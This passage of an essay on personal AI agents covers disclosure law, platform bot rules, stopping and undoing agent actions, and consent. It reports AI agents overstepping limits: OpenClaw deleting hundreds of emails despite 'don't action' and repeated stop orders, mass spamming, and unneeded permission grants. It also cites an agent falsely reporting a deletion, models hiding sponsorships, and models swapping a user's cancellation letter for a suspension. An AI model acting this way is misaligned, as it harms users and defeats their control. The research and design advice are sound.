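MJ Rathbun openly presented itself as an AI agent, but Shambaugh did not have the name of a person who was responsible for it and could stop it. Someone dealing with an agent may need to know both that it is an AI and who is responsible for it, and European rules now address both.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide AI systems meant to interact with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The duty falls on the company that provides the furniture seller's agent, not on the seller. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) add that an agent must also disclose on whose behalf it is acting. The text of the Article, reproduced in Eduverse's *Transparency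 obligations for certain AI systems*, doesn't include this second requirement. The guidelines aren't binding, so the EU's Court of Justice may eventually have to decide whether the Commission is right.

Whether a message needs a notice depends partly on how it is sent. The Commission exempts AI text that a human has "properly reviewed and sent", but the mere possibility of human review isn't enough. A draft that the seller reads and sends herself needs no notice. A message she approves needs none if she actually read it, which is doubtful if it was the fiftieth request that day. If the agent sends a message after a delay unless she cancels it, she has only had the chance to review it, so it probably does need a notice. The same is true of messages that the agent sends within limits or freely.

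One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough. The Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as financial advice or conversations with children, and the agent must also say it is an AI when someone asks. A line in the terms and conditions, a vague word like "assistant" or a hidden digital mark isn't sufficient notice by itself. In the desk sale, the agent's first reply could begin "I'm an AI agent answering for Ruth, who is selling this desk."

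Users themselves must label deepfakes. They must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Purely personal use is exempt, but the Commission counts any activity that regularly earns money as professional. The rules therefore cover the furniture seller but not someone selling one old keyboard, though a post about a desk is unlikely to count as a matter of public interest.

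Providers must also mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect. This duty began on 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market in August. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026).

Users have a reason not to disclose an AI's help, because disclosure can make people trust them less. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people distrusted Airbnb profiles that they thought an AI had written, and trusted an email's writer somewhat less after learning that an AI had helped. Draxler and colleagues' participants didn't disclose the AI's help when the choice was theirs. But the notice is for the buyer who would have behaved differently had he known about the AI. The software should add it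 to the first message automatically, so that disclosure doesn't depend on the user's candour or on the model including it.

### What the platforms allow

A user's permission isn't enough if the platform forbids what the agent does. Under X's *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, connecting an account to an app doesn't by itself count as consent to automated actions. A single "connect" button that also switched on automatic replies would therefore not be enough. The developer must describe the kinds of action, get the user's express consent, and stop as soon as she asks. If the app's purpose changes substantially, the developer must get her consent again.

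X allows ordinary automated posts but is much stricter about replies. An automated account may reply only to people who have invited contact, and only once per interaction. Anyone who runs an AI reply bot needs X's written approval first. In February, X also restricted automated replies on most developer plans for its API, the interface it provides for other software (PiunikaWeb, 2026). X's *Developer Guidelines* require automated accounts to carry an "Automated" label, name their operator and link to an account that a person manages.

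Personal agents that work by operating a browser are a particular risk on X, which forbids automation that bypasses its API and may permanently suspend an account for it. X also holds users responsible for what connected apps do in their name.

On 25 March 2026, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that the site would label permitted automated accounts "App" and check that some users are human (PPC Land, 2026). The labels were to appear on profiles from 31 March, and developers can register their software to receive one (Help Net Security, *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*, 2026).

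Labeling an account as automated suits a weather bot better than a person who writes some messages herself and leaves others to an agent. Readers will discount her own words if she labels the account and mistake the agent's words for hers if she doesn't. She can instead give the agent a separate account or put a notice in each conversation it handles.

In August 2025, Bluesky's developer guidelines counted automated interactions that notify someone, including replies, follows and likes, as spam. Bluesky added a voluntary label for automated accounts in March 2026. According to the blog astral100, a user asked several undeclared bots to adopt the label. One did so within hours, but two others continued without it, one of which was posting about 142 replies a day. This is one blogger's anecdote, but it illustrates a weakness of voluntary labels, since the accounts people most want to identify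 have the least reason to use them.

Wikipedia is the strictest of the four about content. Its English edition previously banned only new articles written from scratch by AI. In March 2026 its editors adopted a stronger guideline that lets a model suggest refinements to an editor's own writing but not add content of its own, according to Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, operators also need approval for a bot's tasks, and a bot that edits at another user's direction must disclose who that user is. A notice doesn't replace approval, and an editor blocked TomWikiAssist even though the account's user page included a notice that an AI agent ran it, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*.

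### Limits for a small seller and a city councillor

The limits below combine several of the arrangements for sending. They are an untested starting point, and the numbers in particular should change once the user has read a few weeks of the log.

| | Furniture seller | City councillor |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | People who have asked about a current listing | Residents who have written to her office |
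| The agent may send alone | Answers about size, condition and availability | Acknowledgements, office hours and public meeting dates |
| Facts it may state | Those in the listing | Those on the council's website |
| She approves each one | Prices, pickup times and her address | Replies about a resident's own case |
| The agent only drafts | Replies to complaints and reviews | All public posts and replies, and anything about a named person or a vote |
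| The agent never reveals | Where she is, or what other buyers have offered | One resident's details to another |
| Number of messages | 40 a day, and 6 to one buyer before she takes over | One acknowledgement per message received |
| Notice | The first reply states that an AI agent is answering for her | The same, with the name of a staff member to contact |
| The agent stops and alerts her | When a buyer is angry or asks for a person | When a resident mentions danger, legal action or the press |
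| Expiry | When the item sells | After a month, unless she renews it |

The seller's limits leave prices and visits to her, as Robb would have done when selling his keyboard. The agent may not mention where she is, so it won't reveal to a buyer that her house is empty, even if it has already given them her street. It drafts replies to complaints but doesn't post them, because an apology can admit a fault that she would dispute.

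The daily maximum limits how often the agent can repeat a mistake, though it won't prevent the first one. If the agent misreads the width of the desk, it can repeat the error in at most 40 messages a day before she checks the log. The limit of six messages per buyer guards against someone who keeps rephrasing a request until the agent agrees.

The councillor needs tighter limits in public because a single post can reach the whole city. Her opinions are also harder to check than a desk's measurements. A list of approved facts can't settle whether she supports a new bus lane, and an agent that infers her view from old speeches could commit her to a vote. Scheduled meeting notices are much less risky, so she could later let the agent post them on its own, using wording she has already approved.

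A second model has to read each message to enforce the limits on facts and detect signs of anger or danger, and it will miss some cases. The seller should therefore not give the agent access to her address until she has agreed to a visit.

On X, the councillor's agent would need the company's approval before replying to anyone by itself. She avoids that requirement if the agent only drafts posts and she reads each one and publishes it by hand. Under Article 50, a text post on a matter of public interest then needs no AI label either, as long as she takes editorial responsibility for it.

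## Stopping the agent and undoing what it did

Limits like the seller's and the councillor's make bad actions rarer but don't prevent them all. When an agent starts doing something its user doesn't want, she has to stop it and then repair what she can.

### The inbox case

In February 2026, Summer Yue lost control of an agent that was sorting her email. Yue directs research on AI alignment and safety at Meta, according to Fortune (2026). She had asked OpenClaw, the agent from the student study, to look through an inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting messages anyway.

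Willison (2026) quotes Yue's posts and describes her screenshot of the conversation with her agent, OpenClaw. At 6:00 pm she asked it what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she told it to stop again, in capitals. OpenClaw kept running commands, one with a note about looping until everything old was gone. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it. By the time she shut down its processes, it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

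Yue had tried the same task for weeks on a small practice inbox, where it worked. She thought the real inbox was so large that OpenClaw had to compress the conversation (called compaction) and lost her instruction. She wasn't sure this was the whole cause. She had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed one.

OpenClaw later apologised and told her it had saved a rule in its memory to show a plan and get approval before acting. The rule was another instruction to the model, like the one that had just failed.

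### How compaction loses a rule

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation gets close to that limit, the agent's software has a model summarise it, discards the original and continues from the summary. If the summary leaves out a rule from the user's first message, the agent no longer has that rule.

In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues re-created Yue's task with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from 2025. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. Afterwards, a scripted message told it to continue but didn't authorise any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary had kept the rule in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those (8%), and in 28 of the 75 where the rule was missing (37%).

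When the researchers repeated the rule right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In one session, the summary had turned the request for suggestions into a plan to delete promotional emails and spam. A mistake like that may explain why a reminder wasn't always enough.

More powerful models lose rules too. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave several of them long programming tasks, some with three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary dropped about one of the three rules, and by the tenth, about two were missing. In real sessions between programmers and agents, summaries were about six times as likely to drop instructions about how to work or what to leave alone as descriptions of what to build.

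Salle and colleagues point out that an agent can recover most of what it needs for a task by rereading its files, but the user's rules exist only in the conversation. Compacting the conversation more often barely changed the task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, although the older GPT-5.3-Codex did clearly worse on one of the three sets of tasks. A user who judges an agent by its results may therefore not notice that it has lost her rules.

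Wang and colleagues reduced the loss by having a small model copy each rule from the user's messages into a separate list, which the software adds to the summary. The list kept over 90% of the rules, compared with an average of 17% for ordinary summaries. In multiple-choice tests, the model then chose the permitted option at least 93% of the time. That may be reliable enough for a writing style preference, but not for permission to delete ten years of email.

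### Limits outside the model

Yue's original rule and her later messages could work only if the model received, understood and followed them. It isn't clear which of these steps failed when she told it to stop. A limit in the surrounding software doesn't depend on any of these steps. For example, according to Anthropic's documentation, if a Claude Code user bans a tool partway through a session, the model can't use it from the next call onwards.

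Even an enforced limit covers only the route it controls. According to guidance from the University of Vermont, Claude Code can reach a file through its file tools or through terminal commands, and a control on one doesn't automatically cover the other. OpenClaw was deleting Yue's emails with terminal commands, so switching off a separate "delete email" tool might not have stopped it.

Yue had asked only for suggestions, so she could have given OpenClaw permission to read her email but not to change it. That would have been a firmer limit than her instruction, which covered only when the agent had to ask. Lecture slides from UT Austin distinguish what an agent can access from when it must ask, and advise users to set both deliberately.

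Software can't enforce a wish like "delete only what I won't miss" this way, because following it takes judgement. A user who delegates that decision needs a way to intervene when the agent gets it wrong.

### Ways to intervene

| Means of override | What it does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Holds the next action and keeps the work so far | An action already under way may still finish |
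| Stop | Ends the run | The task is left half done, or the model ignores the message |
| Edit the plan | Changes the remaining steps | The model returns to the old plan |
| Refuse one step | Blocks a single action | The agent gets the same result another way |
| Refuse an approach | Rules out every way of getting that result | The software doesn't recognise all of them |
| Revoke access | Cuts the agent off from an account | The agent has already read or sent the information |
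| Undo | Restores an earlier state | No earlier state exists, or the user doesn't notice the mistake |

A stop button should halt the software that runs the agent, instead of sending the model another message. It should also work from any device the user normally carries.

Salerno and colleagues use a password to illustrate the difference between refusing a step and refusing an approach. A user can forbid an agent to read her password file, or forbid it to do anything that requires her password. If she forbids only reading the file, the agent may look for the password elsewhere. But she will usually have to express the broader ban in words, which the model can lose or misread. She can enforce that ban by removing something every route needs, for example by changing the password.

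Users can't refuse an action if the agent doesn't have to ask before taking it. Salerno and colleagues interviewed someone who gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed other projects too. The agent had permission to edit all of them, so the interviewee could only stop it or reverse the changes.

### Changing direction after a long conversation

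Editing the plan works only if the agent follows the new version. Compacting the conversation can erase an old rule, but even with the full conversation, an agent may keep following a decision that the user has since reversed.

Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, had six models each discuss a personnel decision with a simulated executive for ten rounds. The executive then reversed course and asked for a message to carry out the new decision, such as an email offering a dismissed employee the old job back. The models wrote it in 197 of 270 runs. GPT-5.5 wrote it in all 45 of its runs, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in only 4, mostly because it first asked the executive to explain or reconsider. When Yang gave five of the models the same requests without the earlier conversation, they wrote all 130 messages.

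Of the 197 messages the models supplied, 71 (36%) contained changes the executive hadn't requested, mostly apologies or softer wording. In another scenario, a founder decided during the conversation to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses carried out that decision. In 45 the model withheld the email, and in 36 it wrote one announcing a pause or delay instead.

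Yang then tested how people respond, using an assistant with scripted replies. The 360 US participants managed an imaginary investment. They first worked with the assistant on a letter supporting it, and later asked for a letter cancelling it. When the assistant wrote the cancellation, 53 of 60 people sent it. Another 60 got a letter that only suspended the investment, with no notice of the change. The full text was on the screen, but 45 of them still sent it. On average, this second group thought the assistant had questioned their decision about as little as the first group did.

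When the assistant objected openly, fewer people sent a letter, but every letter sent was still a cancellation. Between 47% and 60% of people sent one, depending on how the assistant objected.

The substitution probably misled fewer people than the 75% figure suggests. Afterwards, 34 of the 45 said they wanted a suspension, but so did 26 of the 60 people who had received the correct letter. Many participants were therefore undecided anyway. The other 11 still wanted to cancel but had sent a letter that did not do so. Yang asked participants what they intended only after they had acted, so the letter may have changed some minds.

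An assistant can have good reason to question a sudden reversal, particularly one the user hasn't explained. Yang recommends that the assistant tell the user, outside the document, about any departure from the request and get explicit approval. But even asking whether users wanted to hear its view reduced the share who sent a letter to 61%, so Yang would save such questions for important decisions. If an agent keeps following an old plan, the user can also start a new conversation with only the new instruction. Yang's results without earlier conversation suggest that this would often work, though the user would have to repeat any rules that still apply.

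### What the user can undo

| Class | Example | What repair involves |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Moving an email to the trash | Moving it back before the trash empties |
| Compensable | Buying the wrong lamp, or posting a wrong price | A refund or a correction, though the user loses time and some readers never see the correction |
| Irreversible | Giving a stranger a home address, or reading private messages | The user can only limit the consequences |

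One of the notes in Yue's screenshot mentions trashing messages, so she could probably recover many of them. But restoring 400 emails by hand would take more than an hour at 10 seconds each, so software should let the user reverse a whole run at once.

Making up for what an agent did depends on other people. Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, gave OpenClaw access to his iMessage account, and it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed other contacts, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026). Boyd could apologise to those contacts, but they would decide whether that was enough.

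### Delays, snapshots and staged changes

A designer can make more of an agent's actions reversible, for example by delaying outgoing messages for a few minutes or hours. A user who checks in time can then cancel a message before the recipient sees it, whereas deleting it after delivery may be too late.

A snapshot is a copy of files or settings that the software makes before the agent changes them. If something goes wrong, the user can restore the copy, although this can't recall an email that was already sent. The software has to store the copy where the agent can't delete it. Restoring everything also discards good changes made since the snapshot, including the user's own, so it helps to take a snapshot before each batch of changes and let the user restore single items.

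With staged changes, the agent prepares its work separately, and nothing takes effect until the user applies it. An email agent could do this in three steps.

1. It adds the label "suggested for deletion" to messages, using a connection that lets it add labels but not delete anything.
2. The user opens the labelled messages and removes the label from those she wants to keep.
3. She deletes the rest herself.

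If OpenClaw had worked this way, Yue's inbox would have been badly labelled after the agent lost her instruction, but no mail would have been missing. But she would have had to review the whole list, and it is easy to approve a list of several hundred messages as carelessly as a long run of requests.

### How practitioners supervise agents

Programmers already use several of these protections. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees relied on backups and on Git, a system that stores earlier versions of files, to recover from an agent's mistakes. Of the 107 practitioners who answered these survey questions, 82.2% were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, but 23.4% would never let an agent delete files.

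About half of practitioners (50.5%) set limits before an agent starts, 69.2% interrupt, redirect or stop it while it works, and 52.3% check the result at the end. Many combine these approaches, but 40.2% also let agents run with little monitoring. Most (70.1%) watch more closely when the work is important or risky, and 31.8% step back once an agent has proved reliable. One interviewee, who had three hours to deliver some code, described testing that it worked and shipping it without reading it.

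The percentages are only a rough guide, because the respondents reported their own habits and the researchers recruited them through professional contacts and online communities. Programmers also have better ways to undo changes than most people, such as Git, which has no equivalent for a conversation with a buyer.

Repeated approvals can come from haste or habit, so software shouldn't turn them into a standing rule on its own. Designers also shouldn't treat a user's failure to undo an action as approval, since she may not have noticed it. Undoing an action is better evidence of what she wants, because it takes deliberate effort.

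### An assistant that acts first

*When Interfaces “Act for You”* (2026) compared two kinds of shopping assistant. Seventy-two people each did three tasks in a mock online shop while a camera tracked their eyes. In some tasks, the assistant only made recommendations. In others, it filled the cart, applied coupons and chose the shipping, and the participant could undo or edit its choices.

Participants finished in roughly two and a half minutes when the assistant acted, about 26 seconds sooner than when it only recommended. But if it described its actions only briefly, they trusted it less than with recommendations alone (by 0.35 points on a five-point scale), felt less in control (by 0.61) and were more uneasy (by 0.75). The odds that they reversed at least one of its choices were about three times as high.

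About half the participants also saw a preview of what the assistant would do and a short reason. Their trust and feeling of control did not fall when the assistant acted, and they looked at the changed cart about a third of a second sooner. They were still more uneasy when it acted, and about as likely to reverse its choices.

The exact figures may be unreliable, because the paper reports an average rating of 5.176 on a scale that ends at 5. The extra reversals are also partly a result of the design, since someone who dislikes a recommendation can choose another product and has nothing to reverse. The assistant that acted for people always offered undo, so the experiment can't show how much undo helped. It suggests that an undo button alone doesn't make people as comfortable as clicking for themselves, even when the stakes are low.

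### Why taking over is hard

An undo button is also useful only to someone who can tell what needs undoing. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why people who supervise machines often can't tell. She was writing mainly about industrial plants where a computer runs the process and a human operator takes over when something goes wrong.

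Bainbridge first argued that skills fade without use. An operator who has only watched for months is out of practice, yet has to take over when conditions are abnormal and the job is harder than usual. The operator also needs to know what the process is doing at that moment, which takes time to learn. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it. Finally, even a highly motivated person can't keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Keeping a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the most spending on training.

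In her first message to OpenClaw, Yue asked what it was doing. She had to work out the state of her inbox while the agent kept deleting from it.

Undo helps most by easing time pressure. Bainbridge observed that people can solve problems impressively well when they aren't rushed, and that they often correct their errors if they see the results within seconds. If a user can stop the agent and restore what it deleted, she can take an evening to work out what happened. Bainbridge also recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. Shutting down an aircraft's controls in flight would be disastrous, but an email agent can usually stop at any moment without harm. Its software could halt it after, say, 20 deletions in a minute, without waiting for the user to notice.

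Undo doesn't help a user notice a mistake. Suppose an agent moves 400 messages a week to the trash, and two of them are important. She can restore either with one click, but only if she finds it among the others before the trash empties. If she has left her inbox to the agent for six months, she may not know that an invoice was due. A limit on sudden bursts of deletion won't catch the mistake either, because the agent is working at its normal pace.

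Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. The user of an email agent could sort one day's mail herself every few weeks, then compare her choices with the agent's. That would keep her familiar with her correspondence and might reveal mistakes she would otherwise miss. She should also try stopping the agent from her phone during a harmless task, to find out whether the stop button works before she needs it.

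## Establishing consent and responsibility

Stopping an agent doesn't settle who is responsible for what it has already done. The company that supplied it may say that the user gave permission, as Meta did after the keyboard sale. The strength of that response depends on what the user agreed to and what she could have known at the time.

### Testing a typical set-up

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets a demanding standard for consent to the use of personal data. A person must give it freely, for a specific purpose, through a clear act, and with enough information to know what she is agreeing to. She must also be able to withdraw it as easily as she gave it. Companies can sometimes use data on other legal grounds. The conditions for consent are also a reasonable test of whether a person has given an AI agent permission to act for her.

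Suppose a woman connects her email account to an agent. A screen lists permission to read, send and delete messages, and she clicks "Allow". Then she tells the agent to keep her inbox under control.

She can see on the screen which tools the agent will use, but not what it will do with them. Nobody could tell her that, because the messages it will answer haven't arrived yet. Her permission also isn't specific, since one click covers both thanking a colleague and cancelling an insurance policy. Mateescu argues in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* that using a system or accepting a platform's general terms isn't enough to authorize it to act for someone, and that the person has to be able to determine which activities she is handing over.

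A user can decline to use the agent, but if it won't run without permission to delete, using it means granting a power that her task may not need. She has even less choice if her employer picked the product. A separate switch for each power would solve much of this.

Withdrawing consent affects only what happens afterward. Disconnecting the account doesn't take back what the agent has already disclosed, and under the GDPR, the withdrawal doesn't make earlier use of the data unlawful.

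The main defect of this set-up is that the actions are still unknown when the user consents, and a longer consent screen wouldn't fix that. The designer can instead choose what the user consents to.

| She consents to | Example | What she knows at the time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goal | "Sell the desk" | The result she wants | The agent may choose means she would have refused |
| A kind of action | "Answer questions about its size and condition" | Roughly what each message will contain | An unusual message can fit the description |
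| A single act | "Accept $180 from this buyer, pickup on Saturday at 10" | Nearly everything except the consequences | She may click without reading |

Testers approved most of the commands Anthropic had planted even though they consented to each one separately, which seems like the strongest form of consent. Consent to a kind of action works well when the actions are so alike that a user who has seen a few can predict the rest.

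Consent to a goal is the hardest kind of consent to defend, but people often give it to each other. A client who tells a lawyer to settle a dispute can't foresee every letter the lawyer will write. She can still consent sensibly, because the law obliges him to act in her interest and gives her a claim against him if he doesn't.

### What the law expects of a human agent

In law, an agent is a person or company that agrees to act on behalf of another, called the principal, and under the principal's control. In the United States, the rules come mostly from state court decisions, which the American Law Institute summarised in its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006).

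Suppose the furniture seller hires Tom to deal with buyers and tells him not to take less than $200 for the oak desk. Tom has actual authority to do what he can reasonably believe she wants, given what she has said and done, so he has no actual authority to sell it for $180. But if she has told buyers that Tom handles her sales, a buyer who doesn't know about the minimum can probably hold her to $180. This is called apparent authority, and it depends on what the seller led the buyer to believe, so Tom's own assurances wouldn't be enough. She could then claim her loss from Tom.

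Tom also owes her a duty to act only in her interest, and he can't take a secret commission from a buyer. If he also works for the buyer, she and the buyer must both know and agree. He must keep her information confidential, take reasonable care and follow her lawful instructions. He must also tell her what she would want to know, such as a higher offer that came in while she was away.

These duties cover what she couldn't foresee when she hired Tom. When a situation comes up that she never mentioned, he has to work out what she would want, and he may have to pay if he ignores her wishes.

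### Why software doesn't fit the model

Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that AI agents don't provide this protection. Their first reason is that it is hard to say who the agent is. Tom is one person, but what an AI agent does depends on the model's trainer, the company that hosts the model and the developer who builds a product around it. The user can't see or change most of their choices. Outsiders can also influence the agent through prompt injection.

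Cheong and colleagues then argue that AI agents can't perform the duties. On loyalty, they cite a test of 23 models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. Their other examples come largely from *Agents of Chaos* (2026), by Shapira and colleagues. One agent reported that it had deleted some names from its memory, but it had removed them only from a file, and they were still in the conversation it was working from. Another reset an entire mail server to delete one email. Agents also disclosed 124 emails containing details such as bank accounts and medical records, after someone who wasn't the owner called the request urgent.

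Finally, Cheong and colleagues argue that enforcement is difficult because software has no money, reputation or licence to lose, as a human agent might. A user could sue the companies behind the software instead, but might struggle to prove which of them caused the harm. Other scholars have proposed extending the rule that makes employers liable for wrongs their employees commit at work. Cheong and colleagues reply that courts applying this rule ask whether the employee had personal motives or could foreseeably have made such a mistake, and that these tests don't suit software.

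The argument about duties is weaker than it looks because the law doesn't require people to be loyal or competent before they can become agents. If Tom is careless, he is still an agent, and his carelessness makes him liable. The failures may also become rarer as models improve, as Cheong and colleagues accept. But a better model still wouldn't have a bank account, so the enforcement problem would remain.

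A good reply to that problem is to treat the company that offers the AI as the agent. Companies have long acted as agents while relying on staff, suppliers and software, and a travel agency's client doesn't need to know who wrote the agency's booking system. A company that offers an AI agent could likewise owe an agent's duties and use the software to carry them out. It has money and a reputation to lose, and it can pursue its own suppliers more easily than the user can. A court could ask whether an act was part of the service the company offered, without looking for personal motives.

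A duty of loyalty would still be difficult to meet. The same company's software may act for both the buyer and the seller in a sale, and a human agent in that position would need informed consent from both. A company that earns money from advertisers would also have to change how its agent recommends products, or at least disclose the conflict. These conflicts are reasons to impose the duty, but they suggest that few companies will accept it voluntarily.

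Cheong and colleagues also want liability to rest with whoever can best manage the risk. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether existing agency law can assign it that way or legislators need to act. Cheong and colleagues recommend that companies meanwhile tell users plainly that an AI agent has no legal duty of loyalty to them. Until the law imposes one, the furniture seller has good reason to give her software narrower permissions than she would give Tom.

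### Agents that press "Allow"

Some agents also give consent on their users' behalf. An agent that operates a phone will get pop-ups when apps need permission to use the microphone or see the user's contacts. If the agent presses "Allow", the app usually keeps that access until someone revokes it.

*"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested how four models respond to permission requests. Each model worked through 67 tasks in five Android apps, and the researchers showed a permission pop-up at the third step. Some requests supported the task, such as a clock app asking to send notifications when the task was to set an alarm. Others didn't, such as the same app asking for the microphone so the user could stop alarms by voice. Three independent experts checked the researchers' labels and largely agreed on which requests an agent should allow.

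The researchers ran the tests with ordinary instructions and with two additions: a reminder to ask whether the current task really required the permission, and a four-step check that ended by telling the model to refuse anything not strictly necessary. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of needed permissions the model allowed, and the second is the share of unneeded ones it allowed.

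| Model | Ordinary instructions | Short reminder | Four-step check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% / 69.2% | 94.0% / 22.7% | 31.8% / 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 95.5% / 56.1% | 92.6% / 18.2% | 52.9% / 1.5% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 74.2% / 26.8% | 68.2% / 15.7% | 27.9% / 0.5% |
| GPT-5 | 67.6% / 25.6% | 34.9% / 2.6% | 16.2% / 0.0% |

The reminder worked well for Gemini and Qwen, which allowed far fewer unneeded permissions and nearly as many needed ones. With GPT-5, it also halved the number of needed permissions allowed. The four-step check almost eliminated unneeded permissions, but it also led agents to refuse most of the needed ones, so an alarm they set would often never sound. In a smaller test on calendar tasks, adding worked examples led Gemini to allow all eight needed permissions and none of the eight unneeded ones, while GPT-5 allowed only three of the needed ones. Designers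 therefore can't assume that instructions tested on one model will suit another.

The models also relied heavily on whether the app seemed to belong to the task. In one test, the calendar app asked for the user's contacts so that she could share playlists, which makes little sense. The models allowed this request 43 times out of 56 during calendar tasks, but only 6 times out of 41 during music tasks. In another test, also during calendar tasks, they allowed 26 of 32 requests from the calendar app, but none of 32 requests that were identical except for naming a music app.

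The pop-ups were artificial, the comparisons were small, and newer models may choose better. The experts also couldn't know what a particular user would want. For example, someone with limited use of her hands might be glad to give the clock app access to her microphone.

The user should decide whether to grant an app access to her microphone. She asked the agent for an alarm and never saw the microphone request, so it is hard to call the agent's click informed or specific consent, even though the app's maker receives the same signal as if she had clicked. The researchers suggest separating permission decisions from the task, so that software approves only well-tested, low-risk requests and sends the rest to the user. They haven't tested this design. Where a phone offers "only this time", a designer could also restrict the agent to that option, so that a wrong choice doesn't stay in effect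 for months after the task is done.

### Contracts, automated decisions and oversight

In the United States, an AI agent can commit its user to a contract that no human has read. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law adopted by every state except New York, defines an electronic agent as a program used to act or respond without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew what the programs were doing or looked at the terms. A program can also form a contract with a person. New York has its own law on electronic signatures. The federal E-SIGN Act also recognises contracts made through electronic agents if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person who would be bound.

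If the furniture seller's AI agent accepted $180 against her instructions, she would therefore probably have to honour the sale, as she would if Tom had made it. The Act doesn't directly address programs that depart from their users' instructions. According to its official comments, the necessary intention comes from a person's decision to program and use the machine. The drafters had programs with fixed instructions in mind, but they foresaw that later ones might act autonomously and left courts to adapt the definition.

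The Act lets an individual avoid being bound by some mistakes she makes when dealing with someone else's automated system, for instance if she types 100 instead of 10 and the system gives her no chance to correct it. The wording probably doesn't cover mistakes made by her agent. General contract law may still help her if the other side must have known the price was a mistake.

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human review, give their own view and contest the result.

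An organisation can't avoid Article 22 just by having a person act on whatever the software produces. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. The same reasoning could apply to a letting company that relies heavily on an agent's ranking of tenants. The article wouldn't normally apply to an agent that declines an offer for a desk, because the effects aren't serious enough.

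Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can supervise them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. An approval button would meet this standard poorly if people pressed it without reading what they were approving.

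Most personal agents fall outside Article 14, however, because they aren't "high-risk", a legal category that covers listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that answers buyers isn't normally high-risk, but one that ranks job applicants is. The article also doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but amendments agreed that year delayed it until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

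The UK's consumer authority, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* that they are responsible if an agent they use does something illegal, even if someone else designed or supplied it (Taylor Wessing, 2026). The guidance isn't legally binding (RPC, *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, 2026), but the consumer law behind it is. Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 10% of a company's annual global turnover.

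Under British guidance for businesses that use AI agents to deal with customers, a furniture seller can't blame her software supplier if her agent tells a buyer that a veneered desk is solid oak. Because the guidance is written for businesses, it gives little help to a customer whose own agent buys the wrong desk.

### When a platform forbids the agent

Since November 2025, Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been in court over whether a user's permission is enough to let her AI agent use a platform whose rules forbid it.

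Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Amazon had told Perplexity before the launch that Perplexity's AI products weren't allowed in the store. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) then demanded that Perplexity stop using agents there covertly. Amazon could have blocked the agent if Comet had signaled that it was active, but Comet didn't.

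Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. The federal law penalises anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that on 9 March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems while the case continued. The judge found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. She relied on a case in which the company Power Ventures kept sending messages through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop.

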